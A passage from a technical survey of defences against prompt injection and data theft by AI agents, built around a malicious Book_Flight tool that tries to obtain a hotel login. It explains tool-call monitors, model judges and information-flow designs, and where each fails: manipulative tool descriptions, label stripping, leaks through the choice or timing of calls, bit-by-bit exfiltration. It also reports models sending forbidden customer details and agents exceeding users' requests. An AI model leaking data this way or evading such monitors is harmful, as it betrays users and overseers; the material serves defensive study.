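An attacker can steal the hotel login through Book_Flight's arguments only if the software runs a call to that tool containing the login. Before each call runs, a program can check it against a set of rules, then allow it, change it or block it. If the program blocks the call, the login doesn't reach Book_Flight, even though the model has obeyed the injected command.

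### Three requirements for the check

A reference monitor is a program that checks every attempt to use a file, program or device against a list of what the user may do. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described the idea for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer.

Anderson sets three requirements for the monitor. It must check every access, because any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security system and needs the same scrutiny. It must be tamper-proof, because a monitor that an attacker can alter gives no protection. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. Anderson's example of failure is GCOS III, an operating system that mostly ran with its memory checks suspended and, at 200,000 to 300,000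 instructions, was far too large to verify.

Narisetty and colleagues use the same requirements as a checklist for agents. A monitor on tool calls misses anything that happens outside a call, such as a local tool's code reading the disk and sending the files elsewhere. The monitor is open to tampering if the agent can edit its own permission settings, or if text from a tool can change the rules. A short program that compares arguments with rules is fairly easy to verify, but a language model that judges the calls or writes the rules is not.

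### Rules on names and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that works from fixed rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool, and can set conditions on the tool's arguments. Progent checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that no rule allows. After blocking a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so the model can try something else.

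The simplest policy for the Tokyo trip, allowing all four tools by name, would not prevent the theft, because the user asked for a flight and Book_Flight is therefore authorised. Limiting Book_Flight to one call wouldn't prevent it either, because a manipulative tool description could get the hotel login into that call. The limit could also block a legitimate booking that needs a second attempt.

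The rule has to specify whose login may go into the arguments. In a simplified form of Progent's notation, it could be:

allow Book_Flight when username == FLIGHT_USER and password == FLIGHT_PASSWORD

FLIGHT_USER and FLIGHT_PASSWORD stand for the username and password the user gave for the flight site. Both arguments in the first call match, so Progent runs it. The second call uses the hotel account's username and password, so the condition is false. No other rule allows the call, so Progent blocks it. The model receives an error message and can go on to call Plan_Trip, so the user still gets an itinerary. ParamCheck compares arguments similarly but only issues a warning.

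This rule works because the request specifies which login belongs to which site and each argument has one correct value. If Book_Flight also had a free-text field for special requests, the rule would probably have to accept any text there, including the hotel password. Progent's own example has this gap, because it limits a Slack message to one recipient but allows any text in the message. Narisetty and colleagues rate Progent's protection of confidentiality as only partial.

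### Letting a model write the rules

Writing a new policy by hand for every task would be tedious, so Progent has a language model write one from the user's request and the list of tools. The model can't always know at the start what the task will need. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The agent then finds that the list includes a summary on Slack, so it also needs permission to read other messages and post the result.

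Progent therefore lets the model propose a new policy after a tool has returned its output. An attacker may have written part of that output, so a separate program compares the proposal with the current policy. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Every call that the new policy allows must already be allowed under the old one. Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. A proposal that would permit any new call needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions.

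Suppose Book_Flight's reply leads the model to propose a rule that accepts the hotel login. The solver detects that this would permit a new call, and the theft fails unless someone approves the change. This guarantees that permissions can't grow without approval, but not that the first policy was right or that the approver will notice the problem.

The first policy is a weak point if the tool itself is malicious. Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls what tools return, but they trust everything the model reads when writing the first policy, including the tool descriptions. If Book_Flight's description gave a plausible reason for needing the hotel login, the model might write a rule that permits the theft from the start.

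### What Progent achieved

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, and automatically approved every proposed policy expansion to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. They report that utility stayed about the same on both.

On AgentDojo, most of the protection came from the first policy. With no later updates, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed updates would have needed approval. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but the researchers assumed that this person had strong security awareness and would reject a malicious address.

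The result also held with models other than GPT-4o. Fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded with each of the other models that wrote the policies. When GPT-4o wrote the policies for other agents, the attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.8% to 0.3% for a 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model. These models are old now, but the approach should also work for newer agents because the monitor's decision doesn't depend on whether the agent resists the command.

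The failures on Agent Security Bench are more worrying for someone who installs a malicious tool. In most of them, the attacker's tool seemed relevant to the task and closely resembled a legitimate tool in name and description, so the policy writer allowed it. Handwritten rules based on knowledge of which tools to trust reduced the rate to zero, but a user wouldn't install Book_Flight if they already knew it was malicious.

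When Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, they allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task. This is reasonable for preventing unwanted payments but riskier for confidentiality, because a search query can carry private data to whoever operates the search service. Researchers have since tested Progent against attackers who know how it works.

### Asking a model whether the call serves the task

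A language model can judge a call that no fixed rule covers. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, built a monitor on the principle that everything an agent does should serve the user's request. A model extracts the tasks in that request, then scores each later instruction or tool call from 0 to 1 on how much it contributes to each task. If a call scores zero on every task, Task Shield blocks it and reminds the agent what the user wanted. It also flags unrelated instructions in tool outputs.

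A tool call can score high even if it only helps indirectly, such as checking which meeting rooms are free when the user wants to book one. The table shows the results on AgentDojo, as percentages, against the strongest of three attacks. The same model served as agent and judge.

| Model | Task Shield | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
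| GPT-4o | Off | 47.7 | 69.1 | 50.1 |
| GPT-4o | On | 2.1 | 73.2 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | Off | 27.2 | 68.0 | 49.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | On | 2.2 | 68.0 | 54.5 |

Task Shield stopped most attacks without reducing utility. The researchers ran each test only once, on one benchmark and one family of models. GPT-4o with Task Shield did worst in banking, where 6.3% of attacks still succeeded, perhaps because a fraudulent payment resembles the payments that users request.

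The second call to Book_Flight has the same problem. A repeated booking attempt can look like a step towards getting the flight, so it might score above zero despite the wrong login. The judge would have to check that each argument serves the task, as well as the call. Jia, Qin and colleagues also acknowledge that their judge is vulnerable to attacks designed against it, since it is a language model that reads tool outputs.

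Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the tool outputs or the agent's explanations. A command hidden in a tool output therefore can't reach the judge directly, and the agent can't persuade it to approve a bad call. But the judge often can't tell where a value came from. In the Tokyo example, it could recognise the hotel login because the user typed it. If Book_Flight required the hotel's confirmation number instead, the judge would have no record of which tool had returned it.

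The judge works in two stages. A fast filter blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 1.8% of 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft. When a slower stage re-examined the calls the filter had flagged, the share of harmless calls blocked fell to 0.4%, measured on 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff, but the share of thefts missed rose to 5.7%. If one call in 10,000 were a theft, only about 2% of the calls the judge blocked would be thefts. That is tolerable because a blocked agent usually just has to try a different route.

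The judge also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. It might make the same mistake when a user mentions both logins in one request.

An outside test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that such judges help. OpenAI's automatic review cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.0% to 5.8%. The test's best-known result is that none of the 720 attacks on each of three Claude models succeeded with the judge on. This is weaker evidence, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded, on average, against Anthropic's latest models without the judge.

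Automated checks can also be slow and expensive. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found that those that act while the agent is running could cost up to three times as much as running the agent alone. Others kept costs down by refusing tasks early. Much of the cost comes from the models that judge calls or write policies, since a rule that compares two passwords takes very little computation.

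### Matching arguments against known secrets

A monitor can also search a call's arguments for data that the tool must not receive. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the difference between access and authorisation. An agent may need to know someone's income for one purpose without having permission to send it to every tool.

In one experiment, researchers gave five models a product-offer task, a fictional customer profile, and a memo claiming that compliance staff needed the customer's details. In 40 of the 90 sessions where the instructions restricted the use of those details, the models still put at least one forbidden detail in the tool call's arguments. With the strictest instructions, they did so in 8 of 30 sessions. The tool was not malicious, and the agent was supposed to do the task.

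Dong and colleagues propose a monitor that considers five things: the source of the data, the data itself, the purpose, the destination and the argument field. For the Tokyo trip, its rules would be:

- The hotel password, from the user's request, may go to Book_Hotel's password field to book the hotel.
- The hotel password may not go to any field of Book_Flight.

The monitor takes the destination and purpose from records that the software keeps, so a claim in the arguments can't change them. It then searches every argument for protected values, including the free-text field that Progent's rule did not restrict. When it finds the hotel password in the second call to Book_Flight, it blocks the call.

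A monitor that checks each tool call before it runs can recognise exact copies of private data, planted marker values (canaries), and the results of calculations registered in advance. For example, if the calculation that puts a customer with an income of $175,000 in the "premium" tier has been registered, the monitor can stop the word "premium" from reaching a marketing tool.

Exact matching compares characters, so it misses information that has been reworded. For example, a monitor that protects the phrase "heart surgery on Friday" would not stop the model from sending Book_Flight the phrase "a cardiac operation at the end of the week", which gives the attacker the same information. This matters less for passwords, which are useless when paraphrased, though a model could still send one in an encoded form. Short values can also cause false alarms, because a passenger's age might match a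 seat number.

The published test of the monitor is very small. In one control, the monitor blocked all 12 forbidden calls. In another, also of 12 calls, it blocked nine and correctly allowed three, which the rules authorised. No forbidden value reached the receiving program in either control.

Dong and colleagues present this as a check that the mechanism works, not an estimate of how well it would work in practice. They took calls from 12 existing artificial sessions and replayed them to a harmless local program, and the monitor had complete records of where the protected data came from. A real agent would produce new calls, paraphrase some data and work with incomplete records. Even if the 12 blocked calls had been a random sample of real attacks, the result would be compatible with a miss rate as high as 22%.

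### Who writes the rules?

Whoever writes a rule for Book_Flight needs to know what the tool does, what the user wants and which data is private. A company can set permanent rules for its staff, but it doesn't know about an employee's trip tomorrow. Progent handles this by layering policies, so an employer's ban overrides whatever the policy-writing model allows for one task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that writing them by hand is error-prone.

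Users may not turn their wishes into firm rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

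The group with rules blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions than the group that was asked to approve each action, by 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Participants with rules had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions until the agent was running. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but that didn't make people more careful with the rest.

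No attacker was involved, so the study doesn't measure theft. It suggests that letting users write rules isn't enough if the rule they usually write is to ask them later. Broad categories would also be a poor defence against Book_Flight, because a user who always allows bookings would allow both calls. Yan's software also sorts tools into categories using their names and descriptions, which an attacker can write.

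### When the user has to decide

A person could easily stop the Tokyo theft if the software showed the prompt "Send your hotel password to Book_Flight?", but many prompts are less helpful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a study of approval screens, includes a conventional design that doesn't show the call's arguments, so the first and second calls to Book_Flight would look the same.

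Frequent prompts cause approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated judge blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The company was promoting the automated judge, and the testers weren't protecting their own files, so the gap may be smaller in real work. The decline over a session is harder to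 attribute to these factors and is consistent with fatigue.

Users bypassed permission checks from the start in a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files. User approval played a part in 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had switched on automatic approval and 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative. Repeated approval is also weak evidence of what users want. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work.

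Asking the user works better as a last resort than as the main check. Progent would prompt the user about only 6% of its policy updates, and a monitor that detects private data could prompt only when that data is about to be sent somewhere new. Dong and colleagues' design ties each approval to the exact call, so changing any argument cancels the approval. This stops an attacker from getting the user to approve a harmless booking and then adding the hotel login. But to ask a useful question about that login, the software has to identify it as the hotel's, and may be unable to do so once the model has combined the login with other text.

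## Can data be stopped from flowing between tools?

Information-flow control gives every piece of text a label recording what went into it, and the label stays with the data as it moves through the system. Software therefore doesn't have to recognise the hotel login inside a longer message. Girrens and Wang cite a 1976 paper by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning as the classical form of the idea.

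### Labels and how they combine

A label has two parts. One lists the people and tools that may receive the data. The other gives a trust level, which is low if a stranger could have written or altered the data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted.

When a model or tool combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter value for each part. Only readers on both lists may receive it, and its trust level is the lower of the two. If R is a set of permitted readers and t is a trust level, then

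(R₁, t₁) ⊔ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, min(t₁, t₂))

where ⊔ means "combined with". Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give an example: if A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read text that draws on both.

The software checks the labels at each sink. Costa and colleagues use two rules:

- **Reader rule:** a call may send data to a destination only if everyone who can see that destination is a permitted reader.
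- **Trust rule:** a call with serious consequences, such as a payment, may run only if no untrusted data influenced it.

For the Tokyo trip, suitable labels would be:

| Data | Tools that may read it | Trust level |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel login | Book_Hotel | Trusted |
| Flight login | Book_Flight | Trusted |
| Travel date | Book_Hotel, Book_Flight, Plan_Trip | Trusted |
| Reply from Book_Flight | Plan_Trip | Untrusted |

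The first call to Book_Flight contains the date and the flight login. Book_Flight may read both, so the call passes. The second call contains the hotel login, which only Book_Hotel may read, so the reader rule blocks it. If the model put both logins in a free-text field, the combined text would have no permitted readers, so the software would block that call too. The trust rule also blocks the second call, because the model decided to make it after reading an untrusted reply.

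### When labels spread too far

All this assumes that the software knows which data went into each argument. It can't observe that inside a language model, so the safe assumption is that everything in the context influenced everything the model wrote. The Tokyo booking then fails. The request contains both logins, which have no permitted reader in common, so nothing the model writes after reading the request can go to either booking tool. Similarly, once the model has read a page from Search_Site, all its later decisions count as untrusted, so it can't book anything.

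*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem label creep. Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo and found that applying the rules in this simple way stopped every attack. However, the share of tasks completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in the Slack workspace. The main designs differ in how they limit the spread of labels.

### A stricter standard

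Keeping the hotel password out of Book_Flight's arguments is a weaker guarantee than ensuring that Book_Flight learns nothing about it. Computer scientists call the stronger guarantee noninterference. Let x and y be two starting situations that differ only in data the attacker may not read, and let O(x) be everything the attacker can observe when the system starts from x. A system that makes no random choices has noninterference if, for every such pair,

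O(x) = O(y)

In the trip example, if only the hotel password changes, everything Book_Flight's operator can observe must stay the same, including the number and order of calls.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even with the same password. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, therefore compare probabilities. Let P(c, s) be the probability distribution over everything that leaves the system when the secret is s and the rest of the context is c. Noninterference then requires

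d(P(c, s₀), P(c, s₁)) ≤ δ

for every context c and every pair of secrets s₀ and s₁. Here d measures the distance between the two distributions, and δ is the largest difference anyone is willing to accept. The definition covers encoded and paraphrased leaks without having to list them, because it compares everything that leaves the system. But no finite number of test runs can establish it for every possible context, and Li and colleagues use it only as a yardstick for their own system.

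Costa and colleagues aim for explicit secrecy, a weaker property than full noninterference. It requires each fixed sequence of steps to have the same visible effect whatever the secret is, but lets the secret influence which sequence the agent follows. Web browsers make a similar compromise. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any call that outsiders can observe once the agent has read something secret.

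### Fixing the plan first: CaMeL

CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design, prevents distrust from spreading by never showing tool outputs to the model that plans. It uses two models, an arrangement that Willison proposed in 2023. A task runs as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program containing the tool calls.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores each tool's output in a variable.
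3. If a step involves making sense of untrusted text, such as finding a price on a web page, a quarantined model reads the text and returns the value. This model can't call tools or change the program.
4. Before each call, the interpreter checks the source and permitted readers of the arguments against a policy for that tool.

In the Tokyo example, the program calls Book_Flight once. It stores the reply, which includes the request for the hotel login, in a variable that the privileged model never reads, so there is no second call. The policy check matters when the program itself is flawed. If Book_Flight's description misled the privileged model into putting the hotel login in the first call, only a policy on who may receive that login could stop the theft.

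According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

Later tests by Li and colleagues were less favourable. With three newer models, CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than an undefended agent's, and up to 36% of attacks succeeded in the worst category. It is unclear how those attacks got past a planner that never reads tool outputs. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival system, and the way they connected CaMeL to their test software may have put it at a disadvantage. Even so, a loss of seven percentage points looks better than CaMeL's typical result.

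### Hiding only what would change the label: FIDES

FIDES, a Microsoft design, shows the planning model only the fields of a tool's output that wouldn't make the label on the model's context stricter. It replaces the other fields with variable names, so the model might see an email's date but not its subject or body. The model can still pass a hidden value to another tool by naming its variable. FIDES then fills in the value, along with its original label, and applies the rules.

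This allows finer policies than treating the whole context as one block. A policy for a messaging tool can require that only trusted data determined the recipient, but let the message include text from a web search. If the planner needs information from a hidden value, it can have an isolated model read the value and store the answer in a new variable.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. "Simple tracking" means applying the rules to the whole context.

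| Setting | Undefended | Simple tracking | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

The undefended agent carried out 152 attacks and the other two carried out none, after the researchers excluded cases they thought the benchmark had misjudged. The researchers emphasise that FIDES had a task completion rate 8 percentage points higher than simple tracking, but its rate was 34 points lower than the undefended agent's. Some of that loss came from the model confusing variable names, which a better model does less often. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks.

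The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels were bound to cover the places where attacks arrived. They also hid values from the planner only because the values were untrusted, never because only certain readers were allowed to see them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the planner would work if it couldn't read the hotel login, as the Tokyo example requires.

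### Deciding what a call depends on: RTBAS

RTBAS keeps the ordinary agent loop and tries to work out which earlier data each call needs. Before the model writes its next call, a screening program picks out the relevant parts of the conversation. The software combines the labels of those parts and hides everything with a label stricter than the combined label. The model then writes the call from what remains. If the combined label breaks a rule for that tool, the software asks the user whether to allow the call.

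For the first flight booking, the screening program should pick the date and the flight login. The hotel login has a different label, so the software hides it, and the call goes ahead. If the screening program treats the hotel login as relevant after Book_Flight's hostile reply, the login's label carries over to the next call and triggers a question to the user. If it doesn't, the model can't see the login, so it can't send it. A mistake by the screening program can cause an unnecessary question or a failed task, but it can't leak the login as long as the label is correct.

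Zhong and colleagues built two versions of the screening program. The first uses a language model to judge which parts matter, and the second uses a small open model to measure how strongly each part influenced a draft of the call. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, both stopped every attack that broke the rules. Without an attack, the first version reduced utility by 10% and the second by 7.4%. In the Slack tasks, which often involve acting on the contents of untrusted websites, utility fell to 22% and 33% respectively. The software skipped suspicious calls in this test instead of asking a user about them, so utility would have been higher if a user had approved the legitimate ones.

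A second test measured privacy without an attacker, using 37 handwritten tasks in payments, shopping and flight booking. The language-model version asked for confirmation unnecessarily in 3 tasks and failed to ask in 4. Asking about every call would have been unnecessary in 11. The paper reports a false negative rate of 10.8%, which is 4 out of all 37 tasks. The rate is usually calculated from only the tasks that needed confirmation, and there appear to have been 19 of those, which gives 21%. These failures probably reduced utility more than privacy, since the model can't send data that the software has hidden from it. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the extra model calls roughly doubled the time, tokens and price.

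### Checking the whole plan: SPA

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, also has a model write the plan before any tool runs, but SPA checks the labels through the entire plan in advance. The model writes in a small language with six kinds of step, so SPA can trace where every value could go. If any step breaks a rule, SPA rejects the plan and doesn't let the model revise it. SPA also stores results from earlier requests with their labels, so Monday's doctored invoice would still be untrusted on Tuesday.

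On AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, attacks succeeded in 4 of 949 runs with the label check off and in none with it on. The check lowered utility in the absence of attacks from 53.0% to 29.0%, because it rejected about half of all plans. Most of the rejected plans passed one tool's output to another tool that required trusted input.

That is a lot to give up to stop four attacks, but results on this benchmark understate the check's value. AgentDojo's attacks mostly rely on injected commands, which a fixed plan already resists. The labels are meant to catch hostile values, such as a false bank account number in an otherwise sound plan. Girrens and Wang also didn't run an undefended agent, so it is unknown how many of the attacks GPT-5.4 nano would have resisted unaided.

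### Letting the request overrule the label: PACE

PACE makes its decision just before each call runs. Li and colleagues explain why with an example of two email tools with identical code. One comes with instructions for the model to fill in a fixed template, and the other with instructions to copy a password into the message. Inspecting the code can't distinguish the tools, but the resulting calls differ.

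PACE applies two checks. The path check keeps a graph of how data has moved between tools and blocks any call that would complete a route from private or untrusted data to a harmful effect. The authority check compares the call's effects with permissions that the software derives from the user's request alone. This check resembles the rule-based monitors that ignore where data came from, except that it also uses the source of each argument.

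In the version with the full formal guarantee, a call must pass both checks. Li and colleagues tested a more permissive version, in which the authority check can restore a call that the path check blocked. Their experiment with parts of the system switched off shows why they wanted this. The table gives the results as percentages for a sample of tasks with the Qwen-3.8-27B model. AgentDyn is a benchmark of more open-ended tasks.

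| Version | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.4 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 66.7 |
| Path check only | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Authority check only | 0.0 | 64.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 |
| Complete system | 0.0 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 33.3 |

The path check alone made the agent nearly useless, while the authority check alone was almost as safe and allowed far more work. PACE's good results are therefore only weak evidence that tracking data flows helps. On the full versions of eight benchmarks, PACE had the lowest or joint lowest attack success rate in 76 of 79 comparisons and reduced utility by at most three percentage points. The utility loss on the AgentDyn sample was much larger, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the three-point limit doesn't hold there.

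### Who assigns the first label?

The rules can only be as good as the labels data has when it enters the system. Most designs treat the user's request as trusted, but a user may paste in text from a stranger. In one of Zhong and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, RTBAS didn't track a possible injected command in text labelled as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted.

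The Tokyo request is also difficult because it contains two secrets with different permitted readers. FIDES labels user messages as public by default, so the reader rule would let both logins go anywhere unless a developer changed that setting. SPA gives one label to everything the planner copies from a request, so a label that let Book_Flight receive the flight login would let it receive the hotel login too. RTBAS can label parts of a message separately, but someone has to mark those parts. A password manager that returned each login with its own label would solve this problem, because the user would no longer type the logins into the request.

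Tools can also remove labels from data. Zhong and colleagues describe one tool that may send private messages and another that returns sent messages as public data. An agent could send the user a private message, read it back, and treat the contents as public.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) reduces the manual work by taking labels from existing records, such as the sender of an email or the access list of a document. These labels show who owns the information, but they wouldn't show that a hotel password should go only to the hotel tool.

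### Releasing data on purpose

Declassification is the deliberate, authorised relaxation of a label. Useful agents often need it. For example, a user may want a reply to a colleague to mention a meeting from a private calendar that the colleague can't read.

FIDES can decide where an answer may go based on how much information it can carry. The isolated model can return a yes or no, a choice from a fixed list, or free text, and a policy can allow the first two to go where free text may not. One yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but repeated answers add up. A six-digit security code has a million possible values, so the answers to 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to reveal it. A policy that limits the information in each answer therefore also needs to limit the total across answers.

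Shim and colleagues' FlowSeal system uses a separate language model to decide whether to block an agent's outgoing text. Once the agent has read a protected record, ordinary code intercepts everything the agent tries to send to an unapproved recipient. The separate model receives only the protected records and the proposed text, and returns "safe" or "blocked". It doesn't see the conversation, so the person asking for the information can't argue with it directly.

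FlowSeal protects against people who try to talk an agent into revealing someone else's information. Shim and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy and don't consider injected commands, so FlowSeal isn't designed to stop an attack like Book_Flight's. They tried three new attacks on an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2. The attacks obtained 44–76% of the sensitive items when the agent had detailed written privacy rules, and 0.5–2.3% with FlowSeal. With FlowSeal, the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% for the best of the written-rule defences.

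FlowSeal was much worse than the other defences at releasing information when it should. In a test where the owner was willing to consent, it shared 32.7% of the requested items, while the others shared 61–86%. The agent using FlowSeal also asked for consent less often.

The protection also depends heavily on the separate model's judgement. When the researchers made it answer "safe" every time, one of the attacks obtained 24.9% of the items instead of 0.5%. When they made it answer "blocked" every time, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. Shim and colleagues prove that protected information can't reach an unapproved recipient unless this model makes a mistake, but they don't prove that the model will decide correctly, which is the hardest part.

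### When untrusted text has to decide

Suppose the user asks the agent to book a flight to Tokyo for the day of a festival. The date comes from a web page that a stranger can edit, so the trust rule blocks the booking, even though the user wants the agent to rely on the page. Zhong and colleagues give a similar example where a user asks the agent to look up a recipe and buy the ingredients.

In the festival example, a policy for each argument could accept an untrusted date but require that the login and the decision to book come from trusted data. Girrens and Wang suggest such requirements as a future improvement to SPA. An attacker could still supply the wrong date, but not the hotel login.

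Stopping data from flowing between tools is harder when the text an agent reads determines which action it should take. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks and found that in 5% of office tasks, 10% of travel tasks, and about 43% of banking and Slack tasks, the right sequence of calls depended on what the agent read. In one kind of banking task, the agent has to make a payment by following instructions in a file. FIDES blocks that payment by design.

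For simpler cases, FIDES can reduce the text's influence to a small choice. If the user wants meeting requests in their email added to a calendar, the steps are:

1. The software hides the emails in a variable.
2. The isolated model reads them and answers yes or no to whether they contain a meeting request.
3. The planner sees only that answer. If it is yes, the planner asks the isolated model to put the date, time and participants into a fixed form.
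4. The planner passes the form to the calendar tool without reading it.

A stranger can still get a false meeting into the calendar, because the user asked for meetings to be added from email, but can't make the planner send a password instead. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the version they tested on AgentDojo because most of the tasks didn't need it, so its success rate there is unknown.

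CaMeL and RTBAS ask the user to approve such actions, which brings back the problem of approval fatigue. In Li and colleagues' results, CaMeL completed between 0% and 3.75% of AgentDyn tasks, while undefended agents completed 63–75%, which suggests that a fixed plan can rule out much of an agent's work. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks driven by untrusted text the deepest open problem for defences of this kind.

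### Leaks through the choice of call

Private data can influence a call without appearing in it. Suppose the user tells the agent to read a medical test result and fly on Friday if it is positive or on Monday if it is negative. The agent will make one of these two calls:

- Book_Flight with the date Friday
- Book_Flight with the date Monday

Both dates come from the user, and Book_Flight may read them. Neither call contains the test result, so a check on the arguments alone allows both. But if Book_Flight's operator knows the user's rule, they can infer the result from the date. A choice between two equally likely calls reveals one bit, and a choice among k calls reveals at most log₂ k bits. Explicit secrecy permits this leak because the result doesn't change the contents of either call, while noninterference forbids it because the result changes what the operator observes.

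SPA handles this most directly. When a plan branches on a private value, SPA gives every step in both branches that value's label. Book_Flight may not read the test result, so SPA rejects the plan. It treats loops the same way, because the number of repetitions could reveal a private number. The rejection reveals nothing about the test result, because SPA checks the plan before any tool runs and without looking at the value. But the user's request was reasonable, and SPA can't carry it out unless someone relaxes the label.

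The other designs leave more of this channel open. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, one through an indirect dependency like the choice of date and the other through an error that the attacker could trigger. They also discuss leaks through the timing of calls, and their implementation reduces these leaks. FIDES has no guarantee covering the timing or order of calls. PACE can refuse a call partway through a task, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the refusal may reveal information.

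An agent can also leak information by leaving text unchanged. In one of Shim and colleagues' attacks, someone gives the agent a list of true and false statements about a person's health and asks it to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing private, but the remaining statements are true. This attack obtained 75.6% of the sensitive items from an agent with written privacy rules and 2.3% from one with FlowSeal, which uses a separate model to compare each proposed change with the protected records.

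How much these leaks matter depends on the secret. Stealing a long random password one bit at a time would take dozens of tool calls, which a user or a monitor might notice, but a positive-or-negative medical test result is only one bit, so a single flight booking can leak it.

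## Can the private data be withheld, or the routes out closed?

A developer can keep private data away from the model or close the routes out, rather than track the data through the system. Either step removes one part of Willison's lethal trifecta. An agent that never reads a medical test result, for example, can't reveal it through its choice of flight. Willison thinks the routes out are usually the easiest part to remove.

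The simplest way to withhold data needs no new software. A user can book the hotel in one conversation and the flight in another, with no memory shared between them. The second conversation contains only the flight login, so no command from Book_Flight can obtain the hotel login. This is an example of data minimisation, giving the model only the data the current task needs. However, the user has to copy the dates between conversations and loses much of the benefit of an agent that plans the whole trip.

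If the agent must have a credential, the user can choose one worth little to a thief. Willison recommends giving coding agents only keys to test accounts with strict spending limits.

### Placeholders instead of secrets

SecureClaw, which Ma and Schmid published in June 2026, lets an agent use a secret without reading it. Ma and Schmid assume that an attacker may control the model completely, so SecureClaw relies on four components outside the model: a gateway that fetches private data, a store that keeps it, a policy engine that approves actions, and an executor, the only component that can act on the outside world. None of them uses a language model to make security decisions.

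When a tool returns protected data, the gateway puts the data in the store and gives the model a reference ID, an unpredictable string that stands for the data. A record attached to the ID specifies who may use the ID, in which session and until when, and which destinations may receive the data.

SecureClaw's gateway protects data that tools return, but in the Tokyo example the user typed both logins into the request. Suppose the logins are in a password manager instead. The booking then works like this:

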